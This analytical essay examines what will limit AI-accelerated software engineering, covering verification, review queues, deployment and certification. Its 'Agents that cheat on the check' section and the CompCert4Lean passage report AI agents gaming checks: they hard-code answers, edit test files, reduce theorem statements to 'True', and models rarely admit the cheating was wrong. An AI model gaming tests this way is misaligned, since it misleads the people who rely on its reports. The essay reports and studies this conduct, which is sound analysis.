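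Still, human product sense is not very reliable. Ng's team once disagreed about which of four features users would prefer, so they surveyed about 1,000 users, and the result contradicted Ng's instinct. Wu saw little need for a feature that lets people control a coding session on their computer from a phone, but it became popular with users who leave a laptop running at night and direct it from the couch. If product sense consists of guesses corrected by experience, an AI with access to the results of thousands of launches could plausibly acquire more of it than any person.

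Something close to this already happens in online advertising, where automated systems run far more experiments than any product manager could review, as Ng notes. These systems learn fast because millions of people see adverts and respond within seconds. Most product decisions get much less feedback. To find out whether a feature raises the share of users who are still active after 30 days from 20% to 22%, a team needs about 6,500 users with the feature and as many without it, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. A company with 100,000 users could run about seven such tests at a time on separate groups, each taking at least 30 days, but a company whose hospital software has 300 users could not run one.

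More intelligence can reduce the number of tests a team needs, either through better first guesses or through simulated users that predict real users' behavior well enough to replace some tests, but it does not shorten the 30 days. So for products with few users or slow results, teams will probably still have to wait for feedback after they no longer need human product sense.

### Knowing what people want and having the right to choose

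Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop, run by Andon Labs, where an AI agent called Luna decides what to sell and at what price. As the title suggests, Luna's knowledge of the market is imperfect, but its authority comes from the company's permission, not from that knowledge. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and told Luna to do whatever it wanted with the shop, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Even a far better shopkeeper would have needed that permission, and the company can presumably withdraw it.

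People who say that AI can't decide what to build often confuse knowing what people want with having the authority to choose for them. Knowing what people want takes evidence and skill, but an owner, a voter or a customer has to grant the authority. An AI might predict exactly how every resident would feel about each plan for a town's waterfront, but the residents would still disagree, and the prediction would not entitle the AI to choose a plan.

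The need for human knowledge seems unlikely to hold engineering back for long. Where the facts are already recorded, that need may well disappear before a superhuman coder arrives, since Lifland and Jurkovic expect such a system to cope with vague descriptions. AI could need people's tacit knowledge and product sense for a few years longer, mostly where it has no access to the users or gets little feedback. One sign that it no longer needs them would be a blind comparison in which features proposed by agents keep as many users as those proposed by experienced product managers.

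People can keep the authority to decide what to build for as long as they want, without necessarily slowing engineering much. If a founder can approve ten features a week, that is plenty for a team that builds two but a severe limit on agents that could build 200. The founder can avoid this limit by approving a goal and a budget instead of each feature, which is the upward movement that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Delays will probably last longest where many people share the authority, as with the waterfront, because they need time to read, argue and vote.

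People can also gradually lose authority without giving it up. Every production change at Abnormal needs a person's approval, but in one case the company describes, the on-call engineer approved an agent's fix two minutes after marking it ready for review. That may be reasonable for a small repair. If boards came to approve whole product strategies as quickly, people would hold authority in name only. The clearest sign that human authority had ended would be owners giving up the power to overrule the AI.

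## Checking that the software is right

The shop whose checkout kept timing out now has a new retry module, and its owner has decided that no customer may pay twice. Someone still has to check whether the module is right. Verification means checking that a program meets its specification, and validation means checking that a program that meets the specification would do what people need. Teams do both by reading the code, running tests, having other AI systems review the code and, for a small but growing amount of software, proving it correct.

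### Human review

In a code review, a programmer reads a colleague's change before it goes into the product. A good reviewer notices problems that nobody thought to test for, such as card numbers ending up in a log file, and afterwards two people understand the code instead of one. But passing review shows only that a competent person read the change and found nothing wrong.

The time needed for human review grows in proportion to the amount of code. If a careful reviewer reads 300 lines an hour, Bun's half a million lines would take about 1,800 hours, or most of a working year, while the port itself took 11 days. Teams that require a person to read every change can soon have more changes waiting than anyone has time to read. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) reviewed 23 studies and concluded that verification, rather than coding, now limits the speed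 of development.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. The developers had installed a tool that logs each session and records, line by line, whether a person or an agent wrote the code. In the September 2026 data, 59.4% of the lines that agents produced survived into a commit (a saved change to the project), and people deleted most of the rest. In sessions with Claude Code, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on half of their requests, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification on only about 3%.

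The surviving share had been 44.3% in the April release. Better agents probably explain some of the increase, but the number of projects also more than tripled, and the mix of agents changed. Neither figure is an error rate, because developers throw away good code when they change their minds and sometimes keep bad code.

The finding on security is more worrying. Where agents wrote at least 99% of the committed code, it introduced 47 vulnerabilities per 100,000 lines, compared with 12 where people wrote all of it. Part of the difference may arise because people use agents for kinds of software that are more exposed to attack. The sample is also unusual, since it consists of early adopters who agreed to share their logs, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool.

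Baumann and colleagues counted vulnerabilities with Semgrep, an automatic scanner. An agent could run the same scanner and fix what it finds before anyone commits the code. So their figure is better evidence of how little this code was checked than of how good automated checking could be.

### Tests

A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. A passing test shows that the program works for that input, and engineers infer that it works for similar ones. Agents have made tests very easy to produce. A developer who presented an AI-written project at the Topos Institute had 55,223 lines of tests for 45,485 lines of code, and generally no longer bothered to count the tests.

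Most software has too many possible inputs to test them all. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a computer that tested a billion a second would need about 10²² years to get through them. Someone therefore has to choose which cases to test. An AI agent that writes code to resend every timed-out payment might test only payments that failed, and not notice that the code charges customers twice when the first payment went through.

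Agents also often use mocks, which stand in for a real part of the system and return prepared answers. A mock of the bank makes the shop's tests fast and repeatable. But if the mock always confirms successful payments, the tests will never reveal the lost confirmations that caused the trouble. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined 1.2 million commits made in 2025. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. They did not measure whether the tests with mocks missed more faults, and agents have improved a good deal since 2025.

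The best remedy is to take the expected results from a source independent of the agent's understanding of the task. Bun's team had the old program and its tests. The shop has its records, and a simulated replay of last month's 1,000 timed-out payments would expose the 900 double charges. A new product has no such history, so a second agent might write the tests from the owner's original request without seeing the code.

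### Agents that cheat on the check

An agent can also pass a test without doing the task, for example by writing the expected answers into the program or editing the test file. Researchers call this reward hacking because models can learn it in training, where passing a check earns a reward.

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a 25-scenario test of how often AI agents cheat. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Small differences mean little with so few scenarios. If all 25 count equally, each makes up 4% of the score, so a single scenario could account for the whole gap between the OpenAI and Anthropic models, but not for Gemini's much higher rate.

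Gray Swan argues that even low rates of cheating matter because agents have many chances to cheat each day, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Given 1,000 chances, an agent would cheat about 8 times at the lowest rate and 628 times at the highest. These figures are not forecasts, because the chances to cheat in everyday work may differ from those in the test scenarios.

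Gray Swan also has ties to the companies it ranks. It sells security services to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

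The wide range suggests that cheating depends a lot on how a company trains its models, so it is probably not inherent to using AI. Other models can also catch much of it. In *EvilGenie* (2025), Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld gave agents programming problems in an environment that made cheating easy. An AI judge was highly effective at detecting clear cases, and adding tests hidden from the agents improved detection only slightly.

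### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can look for ordinary mistakes as well as cheating. It reads a change, tries out the program, and reports or repairs what it finds. Reviewing more code takes more computing but not more people, and several reviewers can examine the same change at once.

Extra reviewers help less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose a program has 1,000 faults and each of three reviewers finds 900 of them. If they miss faults independently, all three will miss only about one. But if 50 of the faults come from a misunderstanding that all three share, they will all miss at least those 50, and a hundred more reviewers with the same misunderstanding wouldn't find them. Copies of one model are especially likely to share misunderstandings, and models from different companies may share some too, since they learn from much of the same text.

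Human colleagues also have common blind spots, which makes the comparison with people less one-sided. Teams can reduce the overlap in blind spots by using models from several companies, hiding the author's explanation from the reviewer, or giving the reviewer evidence that the author lacked, such as the shop's logs. Reviewers may also be dishonest. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five leading models that Britain's AI Security Institute tested cheated and, when asked afterwards, called the cheating wrong less than half the time.

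### Formal verification and a faulty sorting routine

Formal verification uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification for every permitted input, not just the examples tested. Chip designers have long used it because a finished chip is hard to correct.

Take a routine that should sort a list of numbers. A first attempt at a specification might require only that the numbers in the output, b, never decrease:

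b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ

Suppose the specification for a sorting routine requires only that the output be in order. A routine that always returns an empty list meets it, and so does one that turns [3, 1, 2] into [0, 0, 0]. A proof checker would correctly accept a proof for either routine, because the specification doesn't require the output to keep the input's elements.

Requiring the output to be as long as the input rules out the empty list but not the zeros. Requiring every number in the output to occur in the input rules out the zeros but still allows [1, 1, 1]. The missing condition is that every number v must occur exactly as often in the output b as in the input a:

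count(v, b) = count(v, a) for every v

One routine that meets both conditions takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into its place among those already sorted. The proof follows the same steps. An empty list is in order. Inserting x into an ordered list just before the first larger number, or at the end if there is none, keeps the list in order and adds exactly one x. Both conditions therefore hold after every step, however long the list is.

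A proof assistant such as Lean checks each step of such an argument with a small program called a kernel. The kernel rejects a wrong proof no matter who wrote it, so nobody has to read the proof or trust the agent that produced it. This makes proofs very well suited to AI, but it also means that much of the remaining risk is in the specification. Running any of the faulty routines once on [3, 1, 2] would have exposed the mistake, which is one reason to keep testing programs that have proofs.

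### AI-written proofs in 2026

The labour of writing proofs used to keep formal verification rare. The verified core of the operating system seL4 has 8,700 lines of C. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or half a day's work per line of code (Kleppmann 2025, *Prediction*).

Small programs have become cheap to verify. VeriContest, a benchmark published in May 2026, contains 1,007 Rust solutions to programming-competition problems, each with a specification. GPT-5.5, the best of ten models tested, produced a valid proof on its first attempt for 14% of the problems when given the program and specification. By October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues had used Claude Opus 5.5 to prove all 1,325 theorems about the programs (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, 2026). The run took 35 hours and cost $1,792. A typical proof took 3.4 minutes and cost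 $1.20.

Serbanuta and colleagues, whose company Asymptotic develops verification tools, used a different proof system and allowed up to 40 attempts, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, 71% of the proofs passed on the first official check. They also tested Opus 5.5 in the benchmark's original proof system on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, and it failed only one. In a second run, a cheaper model tried every theorem first, and Opus tried only those the cheaper model failed to prove. That run also proved every theorem, at a recorded cost of $643.

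*CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger project, in which AI agents moved the core of CompCert to Lean from Rocq, an older proof assistant, in about six weeks. CompCert is a compiler, a program that turns C code into machine instructions, and its first verified version took about three person-years. One expert directed the agents, which wrote 391,963 lines and completed all 4,908 proofs on the project's list. Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages gave technical direction. Like the Bun port, this was a translation, and the agents could consult the original proofs throughout.

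Before most of the proof work began, an audit found that the agents had reduced 1,091 theorem statements to "True", which is trivial to prove and establishes nothing about a compiler. The translated files had still passed their automatic checks. Other agents found the empty statements by comparing the translation with the original. Review and repair of this kind used about 59% of the 83.5 billion tokens (the units in which models process text) in the project's records, and people did very little of it.

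The first complete version also compiled some programs too slowly for practical testing. The theorem guarantees that the compiled program behaves like the original, but not that compilation will be fast.

Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had agents both write and verify new security software, including encryption and a messaging client. An automatic prover confirmed 49,280 conditions. For selected components, this proved that the results were correct, but for the rest it proved only that certain errors could not occur while the program ran. The prover missed some defects, which Philipp resolved through test cases with known answers, trials with other software, or human review.

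There can also be bugs in code that the proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, with random inputs. The tests uncovered a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that the program ran on.

Even so, formal verification has reached widely used products. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* reports that the company is verifying new code in SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows and Azure. A presentation from Lean (2026) quotes SymCrypt's Son Ho as saying the team verifies code faster than it can write it. Cryptography suits this method because public standards define exactly what the code must compute, whereas no standard defines what a shop should do when its bank stops responding.

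### A model in which human checking is the limit

Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, three business-school researchers, have built an economic model in which checking AI's work limits how much people gain from it. Murray explains in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* that, in the model, the cost of having AI do a task keeps falling, but the cost of checking the result does not, because checking takes people's time and experience.

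Suppose a task costs $100 to do and $50 to check. If AI does it for $1, the total falls from $150 to $51, almost all of it for checking. A company can save another $50 by not checking. It keeps the saving, while its customers bear much of the harm if something goes wrong, so competition pushes other companies to do the same. Catalini, Hui and Wu call the outcome a "hollow" economy, in which output surges but its quality and usefulness lag behind. They also expect good checkers to become scarcer, because people learn to check work by doing the junior jobs that AI is taking over.

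The key assumption is that checking remains human work. The proofs of 2026 contradict this for checking a program against a written specification. A machine can check a $1.20 proof without anyone reading it, and the expert in charge of CompCert4Lean sent about one message for every 370 lines. Catalini, Hui and Wu call using AI to check AI a "tempting shortcut", because systems with the same assumptions can confirm each other's errors. This is a good objection to relying on AI reviewers alone, but it has little force against a proof kernel, which follows fixed logical rules and shares none of the model's assumptions about the task. The objection does apply when one AI writes the specification and another approves it.

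Checking could also become much cheaper and still take up more of people's time. Philipp estimates that supervising the agents cost 20 to 40 times less than comparable verification by hand. If the human time needed per line of code fell by the same factor, a team that already verified its software by hand could check eight times as much code in less than half the time, but a hundred times as much code would take 2.5 to 5 times as many hours as before. Most teams have never verified anything by hand, so even cheap supervision of proofs may be an added expense for them.

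Catalini, Hui and Wu therefore seem right that human attention will be scarce, but too pessimistic if they expect the need for it to grow in proportion to the amount of code. How much people have to check depends more on how many distinct guarantees the software must meet for its users. A payment module may grow from 500 lines to 50,000 while the rule that nobody pays twice still fits in one sentence.

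### Reviewing the specification instead of the code

In *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, Hickey (2026) proposes that people review only specifications, perhaps 25 lines, instead of 5,000 lines of code. Automatic checks would first look for mistakes like the one in the sorting example. One check requires a working example, to make sure the proof did not succeed merely because no input meets the specification's conditions. Another plants faults in the program and confirms that the proof then fails. The first sorting specification would still hold if the correct routine were replaced with one that returns zeros, which would show that the specification is too weak. A separate agent would also derive examples from the original request and prove that the specification implies them.

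Most of this is still a proposal, and Hickey's estimate that it would reduce human review by over 90% has not been tested. The extra computing looks manageable. When an agent specified and verified its own code for five Rust components, it used at most 2.9 times as much computing as it did without those steps, and less than 1.4 times as much for three of them.

In the spring of 2026, models were still much worse at writing specifications than at writing programs. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct program from the plain description for 92% of problems, but an acceptable specification for only 48%. Newer models may well have closed some of that gap, as they did with proofs. But VeriContest's competition problems have precise descriptions, whereas the shop's owner asked only for a module to "pay again".

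People can help check a specification even if they cannot read it. An agent can show a shop's owner examples of what the rules imply, and the owner may object to one in which an order ships although the bank has not replied. An experienced engineer can add cases that the owner would not think of, such as the shop's server failing between sending a payment and recording it. Engineers can help in this way for as long as they know of failures that the AI does not. That may be only a year or two for well-documented systems, but it could be longer where the knowledge comes from equipment or organisations that an agent has never observed.

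### When people will trust the checkers

Agents already prove that code meets a specification, compare new programs with old ones and scan for known kinds of vulnerability, all at low cost. These checks will probably stop limiting software before a superhuman coder arrives. Checking that the specification itself is right will limit software for longer, for the same reasons that deciding what to build will.

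Trust in AI checkers may take even longer to build. If a checker has approved n similar releases without a serious failure, then by a standard statistical rule its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show that fewer than one release in 10,000 fails, a company would need about 30,000 releases without a failure. A team that releases ten times a day would take over eight years. A thousand such teams that pooled their records could do it in three days, plus the time it takes to discover faults. But the record is for a particular model, so a company that switches models every few months has to rebuild much of it each time.

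The amount of evidence needed also depends on what a failure would do. Players may forgive a game that crashes once a week, but patients will not accept a heart pump that does. In some fields the law requires a named person to sign off on the software, however strong the evidence is.

Companies could test whether human reviewers still improve ordinary software. They could randomly assign low-risk changes to be reviewed by AI alone or by both AI and a person, then compare the faults that users report after release. If the fault rates were similar, companies would have no reason to keep human review unless someone still wanted it.

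## Getting finished code into use

The shop's retry module has passed its checks, but no customer is using it yet. A colleague still has to review the pull request (the proposed change) and merge it into the main version of the code, and then somebody has to release that version. If the shop buys its checkout from a software company, it also has to install the update. The shop's support staff must learn what the new "payment pending" message means, and its finance department can stop refunding double payments by hand.

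### From lines of code to releases

The best measurements of these later steps come from Demirer and colleagues, who studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. They compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which edit files while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which take a task and return a finished pull request.

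One study found that interactive AI agents raised developers' commits by 109%. People often take up a new tool when they are busy, which can make any tool look productive, so the study matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date one year earlier. It avoided comparisons within the same year because many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately. The same method, applied to two tools without AI, showed no lasting effect from a paid GitHub subscription and a 23% increase from Docker, which packages software.

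The table shows the increase in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column adds up the other three.

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
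| Releases | 10% | 20% | none | 30% |

The study's headline figures of about 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases are cumulative. They combine people who took up autocomplete in 2022 with people who took up agents in 2025, so they don't describe what happened to any one group. Another widely quoted pair, 741% more lines of code but only 20% more releases, is for interactive agents alone. Commentators who contrast eight times as many lines with 30% more releases are mixing the two sets of figures.

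### What the study can show about the cause

Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still review, integrate and release software at their old speed. The pattern fits this explanation. Autocomplete helps only with typing, and its effect fades at the later stages. Autonomous agents create pull requests themselves, and they increase pull requests more than they increase commits.

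But the study did not measure how long changes waited for a reviewer, and other explanations also fit its results. Agents tend to write wordier code, which inflates the line count. A team that releases once a month may put more into each release instead of releasing more often. Some of the extra code may not have been worth releasing. The elasticity of 0.25 is also a rough estimate, since it comes from fitting a simple model to the autocomplete results alone.

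The figures for releases come from far fewer developers than the other figures. Of 17,346 people who started using Claude Code, only 2,800 had published a release in the preceding weeks and could be included. They then published 29% more releases, while the number from users of OpenAI's Codex was practically unchanged. The data cover public projects, so they leave out most of the software that companies write for their own use.

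Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores. The number of new iPhone apps each month rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months stayed flat. Over 2025, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. The researchers conclude that the additional apps mostly fail to reach users. That may be slightly too pessimistic, because if the number of new apps doubled over that period, the number reaching ten ratings would have risen by a third.

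All of this describes the first year of coding agents. Among early users of Claude Code, the tool's effect on commits rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model in November 2025. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI takes over later stages.

### The review queue

Even a small increase in code can cause long delays if reviewers are already busy. Suppose a team's reviewers can handle 10 changes a day. If changes arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others, a standard formula gives the average time from submission to approval as

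1 / (10 − a) days

where a is the number of changes that arrive per day. With 9 arrivals a day, a change takes about one day to get through. With 9.9, it takes about 10 days, so 10% more code has made the wait ten times as long. Above 10, the queue grows without limit. If pull requests rose by 65%, as they did with interactive agents, a team that used to receive 9 a day would receive about 15, and its backlog would grow by about 5 every day.

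In *The Final Bottleneck*, the software developer Ronacher (2026) describes open-source projects in this position. One of them, OpenClaw, had more than 2,500 open pull requests in February 2026. Waiting makes the problem worse, because the main code keeps changing until old pull requests no longer fit it, and by then the contributors may have lost interest. Ronacher sees two ways out. A project can restrict what comes in, as Pi does by automatically closing pull requests from anyone not already trusted. Or it can let machines review the code too, but then people may end up approving each morning what they have not really read. Ronacher finds this troubling because machines cannot be held accountable, so the people who are accountable need to understand what the machines produce.

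I think this is right about systems as a whole but too strict about individual changes. A factory owner answers for bad cloth without inspecting every thread, and Ronacher concedes that the textile industry moved responsibility from the weaver to the factory this way. If 40 changes arrive each day and the team lets AI reviewers settle 80% of them, people get through the remaining 8 in half a day on average. How long the review queue lasts will therefore depend mostly on how many changes a company will accept without human review, which depends on how many problems AI reviewers can detect.

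### Other teams and unwritten knowledge

A change can also affect people who never see the pull request. Suppose an accountant at the shop copies the number of failed payments into a report for the bank every Friday. The retry module changes what counts as failed, so the report will be wrong. An agent can search all the shop's code without learning about the report, because the accountant copies the number by hand and no one has written that down.

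Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build coding agents and surveyed 80 more. Several said that writing code quickly had exposed other work that was always slow, such as dealing with other teams and deploying software. One said that when the reason for a piece of code is not written down, a developer asks whoever wrote it, but the model "has no way to ask".

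A company can give an agent an account on its chat system so the agent can ask the accountant. The company can also write such knowledge down, as Abnormal does, and 84% of the survey's respondents rated this as effective. But most of the interviewees worked at large technology companies, and a hospital or a small manufacturer has probably written down much less.

Getting people to agree usually takes longer than finding out what they know. An agent might discover within minutes that a change affects six teams, but those teams still have to agree on a date and decide who does the extra work. Six teams have 15 pairs that might need to talk, while three teams have only 3. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports that Demirer advises companies to make teams smaller and move people towards merging, releasing and maintaining software.

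### The PHP fixes of October 2026

On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind about 71% of websites, released fixes for two flaws that could let attackers run their own code on a server. A developer had found the first signs of the problem in 2024, but work on a solution stalled repeatedly, partly because the team feared publishing the wrong one, according to ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026). On August 11, 2026, a security researcher and OpenAI independently reported how serious the problem was, and fixing it took another ten weeks. AI tools helped confirm the reports, but people made every decision and worked on every patch. The PHP Foundation, which pays for much of this work, has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff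 and funding likely led to the recent PHP security*.

Then website owners had to install the fixes. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* tracked 87,865 websites that were still unpatched the day after the release. On five networks where the hosting company updates PHP for its customers, 96% of the tracked sites had a fixed version by the next day. On four cloud services where owners install their own updates, only 13% did, rising to 23% after two weeks. Some systems install a fix without changing the version number, so the true shares may be higher, but IPinfo found this could not explain most of the gap.

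Both groups had equal access to the fix, so the delay came mainly from how they had organised its installation. The French hosting company OVHcloud protected more than 6 million websites centrally, as it describes in *php2shell*. Its engineers also wrote fixes for old versions of PHP that the official developers no longer support.

Old versions were a large part of the problem elsewhere. Of the 43 million PHP services that reveal their version, about 24 million ran one with no ready-made update, according to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell*. Moving to a newer version can mean changing and retesting a website's own code. A superhuman coder could do that with little effort, so this part of the delay should shrink. But an agent can only update servers that somebody gives it access to, and some owners have forgotten that theirs exist. Automatic updates don't reach everyone either. After WordPress,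 a popular system for building websites, forced an update in 2026 to fix a flaw of its own, about 18% of the affected sites checked were still unpatched in mid-August, according to the hosting company Falcon Internet.

Owners can move fast when waiting has visible consequences. In October, Google announced that its Chrome browser would soon stop trusting a security certificate that many American universities relied on. IPinfo found 568 of 643 university web addresses still using it on October 21, and only 57 a week later. Owners faced less pressure to deal with the PHP flaws. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that only a handful of break-ins had been confirmed about three weeks after the fix. Most owners who did nothing probably came to no harm, which gives them little reason to hurry next time.

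### Why reorganising takes longer than installing

A security patch doesn't change how people work, but other new technology often brings its largest gains only after people reorganise their work around it, which can take decades. In an American factory of the 1880s, a steam engine typically drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors supplied only about 5% of factories' mechanical power. Their share took roughly another 20 years to reach half, according to the economic historian Paul David.

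Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts, which gained them little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Engineers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and put them in lighter, single-storey buildings. This often meant building a new factory, and an owner whose old one still worked had good reason to wait.

A company that gives its programmers agents but keeps its approval meetings and monthly releases is like a factory that installed one large electric motor but kept its old layout. The company can change its routines without rebuilding anything, so the shift will probably take less than the 40 years it took factories. But people there may have good reasons to resist. A manager who agrees to a smaller team may lose budget and standing. An employee who approves a faster process takes the blame if it fails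 but gains little if it works.

Users also need time to learn new software. If a hospital has 2,000 nurses and a new records system takes two hours to learn, training takes 4,000 hours of nurses' time, however good the teacher is. AI could avoid much of this by adapting the software to the way nurses already work, or by operating it for them.

### Do new firms escape these delays?

A new firm built around AI has no old code and no departments to merge. From the first day, it can record its decisions where agents can read them, and a few people can do work that used to be spread over several teams. One person interviewed by Lyu and colleagues said engineers sometimes no longer need to collaborate, because AI helps each of them do the whole job. The history of electrification offers some support, since fast-growing industries that were already building new factories were among the first to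 adopt the new layout. Demirer and colleagues followed developers rather than firms, so their study can't show whether new firms release more of their code.

But new firms still need customers. A start-up that sells software to hospitals may release ten versions a day, but each hospital has to approve the purchase, connect the software to its other systems and train its staff. A start-up can avoid these delays by competing with established companies instead of selling to them, as a new online shop does, but then it has to grow. A firm that starts with 1% of a market and doubles its share every year needs almost six years to reach half.

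In established firms, the review queue could stop being a serious limit within a year or two of a superhuman coder arriving, at least for software whose failures are easy to reverse. Installation can already take as little as two days when a supplier does it. Reorganisation will probably take longer, perhaps five to fifteen years in large firms, although strong competition could shorten that. During those years, an engineer who knows which departments depend on a system and has their managers' trust can still speed up a change that AI has already written.

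Review and release may hardly limit new firms' output once AI does the coding and checking. The need to win customers could hold these firms back for several years, and longer if those customers are large organisations that have to reorganise before the product is useful to them.

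## Who answers for the result: licences, certification and liability

The owner of an online shop can release a new retry module at any time, but the law sets conditions on who may approve a bridge design, or on the evidence needed to approve a heart pump or flight computer. Licensing laws reserve some designs for engineers who have passed exams and can lose the right to practise. Certification requires the maker to show how it designed and checked a product before the product may be used. Liability law lets the maker decide when to sell a product, but makes it pay for harm the product causes.

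### The engineer's seal

California's Business and Professions Code requires civil engineering plans to carry the seal and signature of a licensed engineer who prepared them or was in "responsible charge" of the work. Other American states have similar laws. Being in responsible charge means directing the technical decisions, so the state board can discipline an engineer who seals drawings after a quick glance.

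In 1981, two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people. A late change to the support rods had doubled the load on a connection, and the engineering firm had approved the drawings without checking the connection. Missouri revoked the licences of the two engineers in charge.

Engineers may use AI for calculations, as they already use other software. But an AI has no licence to lose, so a licensed engineer must still spend time in responsible charge of the work. If a careful review takes 40 hours, one engineer can seal about 45 designs a year. Ten times as many designs would then need ten times as many licensed engineers, or a looser interpretation of responsible charge.

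Most American engineers never face this limit. Except in civil engineering, California's code exempts employees of manufacturers and other industrial companies who work on the company's own products, so the designer of a car's brakes or a heart pump's motor needs no licence. Licensing hardly exists for software. The council that writes the national licensing exams introduced one for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after 81 people had taken it.

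### What the maker of airborne software has to show

Certification reaches further into software, and aviation has one of the strictest systems. Its main standard is DO-178C, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises in the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). The FAA calls the standard an acceptable means of compliance but not the only one. A company that chooses it must meet every objective for its software's level, which depends on how much harm a fault could do. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, gives these totals:

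| Level | Worst effect of a fault | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Reverse thrust slows an aircraft after landing but could be disastrous in the air, so the aircraft's designers require that the reversers never deploy in flight. The team writing the control software turns this into a high-level requirement, for example that the reversers open only if the pilot has pulled the lever and either the wheels are turning or the landing gear is carrying weight. Low-level requirements then specify signals, thresholds and timing, and programmers write code to meet them. At each step, the company has to show that the more detailed version complies with the one above it. It also has to link every requirement to the tests that cover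 it.

Higher levels require more thorough tests. At Level C, the tests must run every statement, and a single test in which the reversers open might do that here. Level B also requires a test in which they stay shut. At Level A, the tests must show that the lever, the wheels and the weight can each change the outcome alone. Four tests are enough for this, the first three with no weight on the landing gear. In the first, the lever is pulled and the wheels are turning, so the reversers open. They stay shut in the second, where the lever is released, and in the third, where the lever is pulled but the wheels are still. The fourth repeats the third with weight on the landing gear, and the reversers open.

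*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) sets out the standard's reasoning step by step for the FAA. Moving from Level C to Level B adds 13 checks that someone other than the developer must make. These include confirming that the requirements are accurate and consistent, the algorithms are right, the source code meets the low-level requirements and the tests cover enough of the code. The checker can work for the same company as the developer, and even for the same manager, according to LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*.

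All this is necessary because a record of safe flights takes too long to build. The usual target for catastrophic failures is at most one in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have to fly for a century without such a failure to demonstrate that with 95% confidence. Regulators therefore have to judge the design and the way the company checked it, and they would have to do the same if an AI had written the software.

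Holloway and Graydon point out that the standard ensures software meets its requirements, but that a team can follow it perfectly while implementing bad ones. It leaves the job of catching bad requirements to a separate safety process. The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case of bad requirements. Its flight-control software pushed the nose down because of readings from one faulty sensor, as its design allowed, and 346 people died in two crashes. More checks of the code against that design would not have prevented the crashes.

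### How a tool can replace a human check

Under DO-178C, a person normally makes the independent checks, but a tool may do so if it is equivalent to human verification. A companion standard, DO-330, covers how a company earns that permission, a process called tool qualification. According to AdaCore, the committee behind DO-330 wanted to encourage automated tools, provided they were at least as dependable as the manual work they replaced.

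A company has to qualify a tool only if it relies on the tool's output without checking it. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) gives the compiler as an example of a tool that usually doesn't need qualification, because the tests of the finished program also check what the compiler did. By the same logic, a coding agent could write Level A software today if the company verified the result as thoroughly as it verifies human work. But the rules would still require all of that verification, which limits how much an agent can speed up the whole project.

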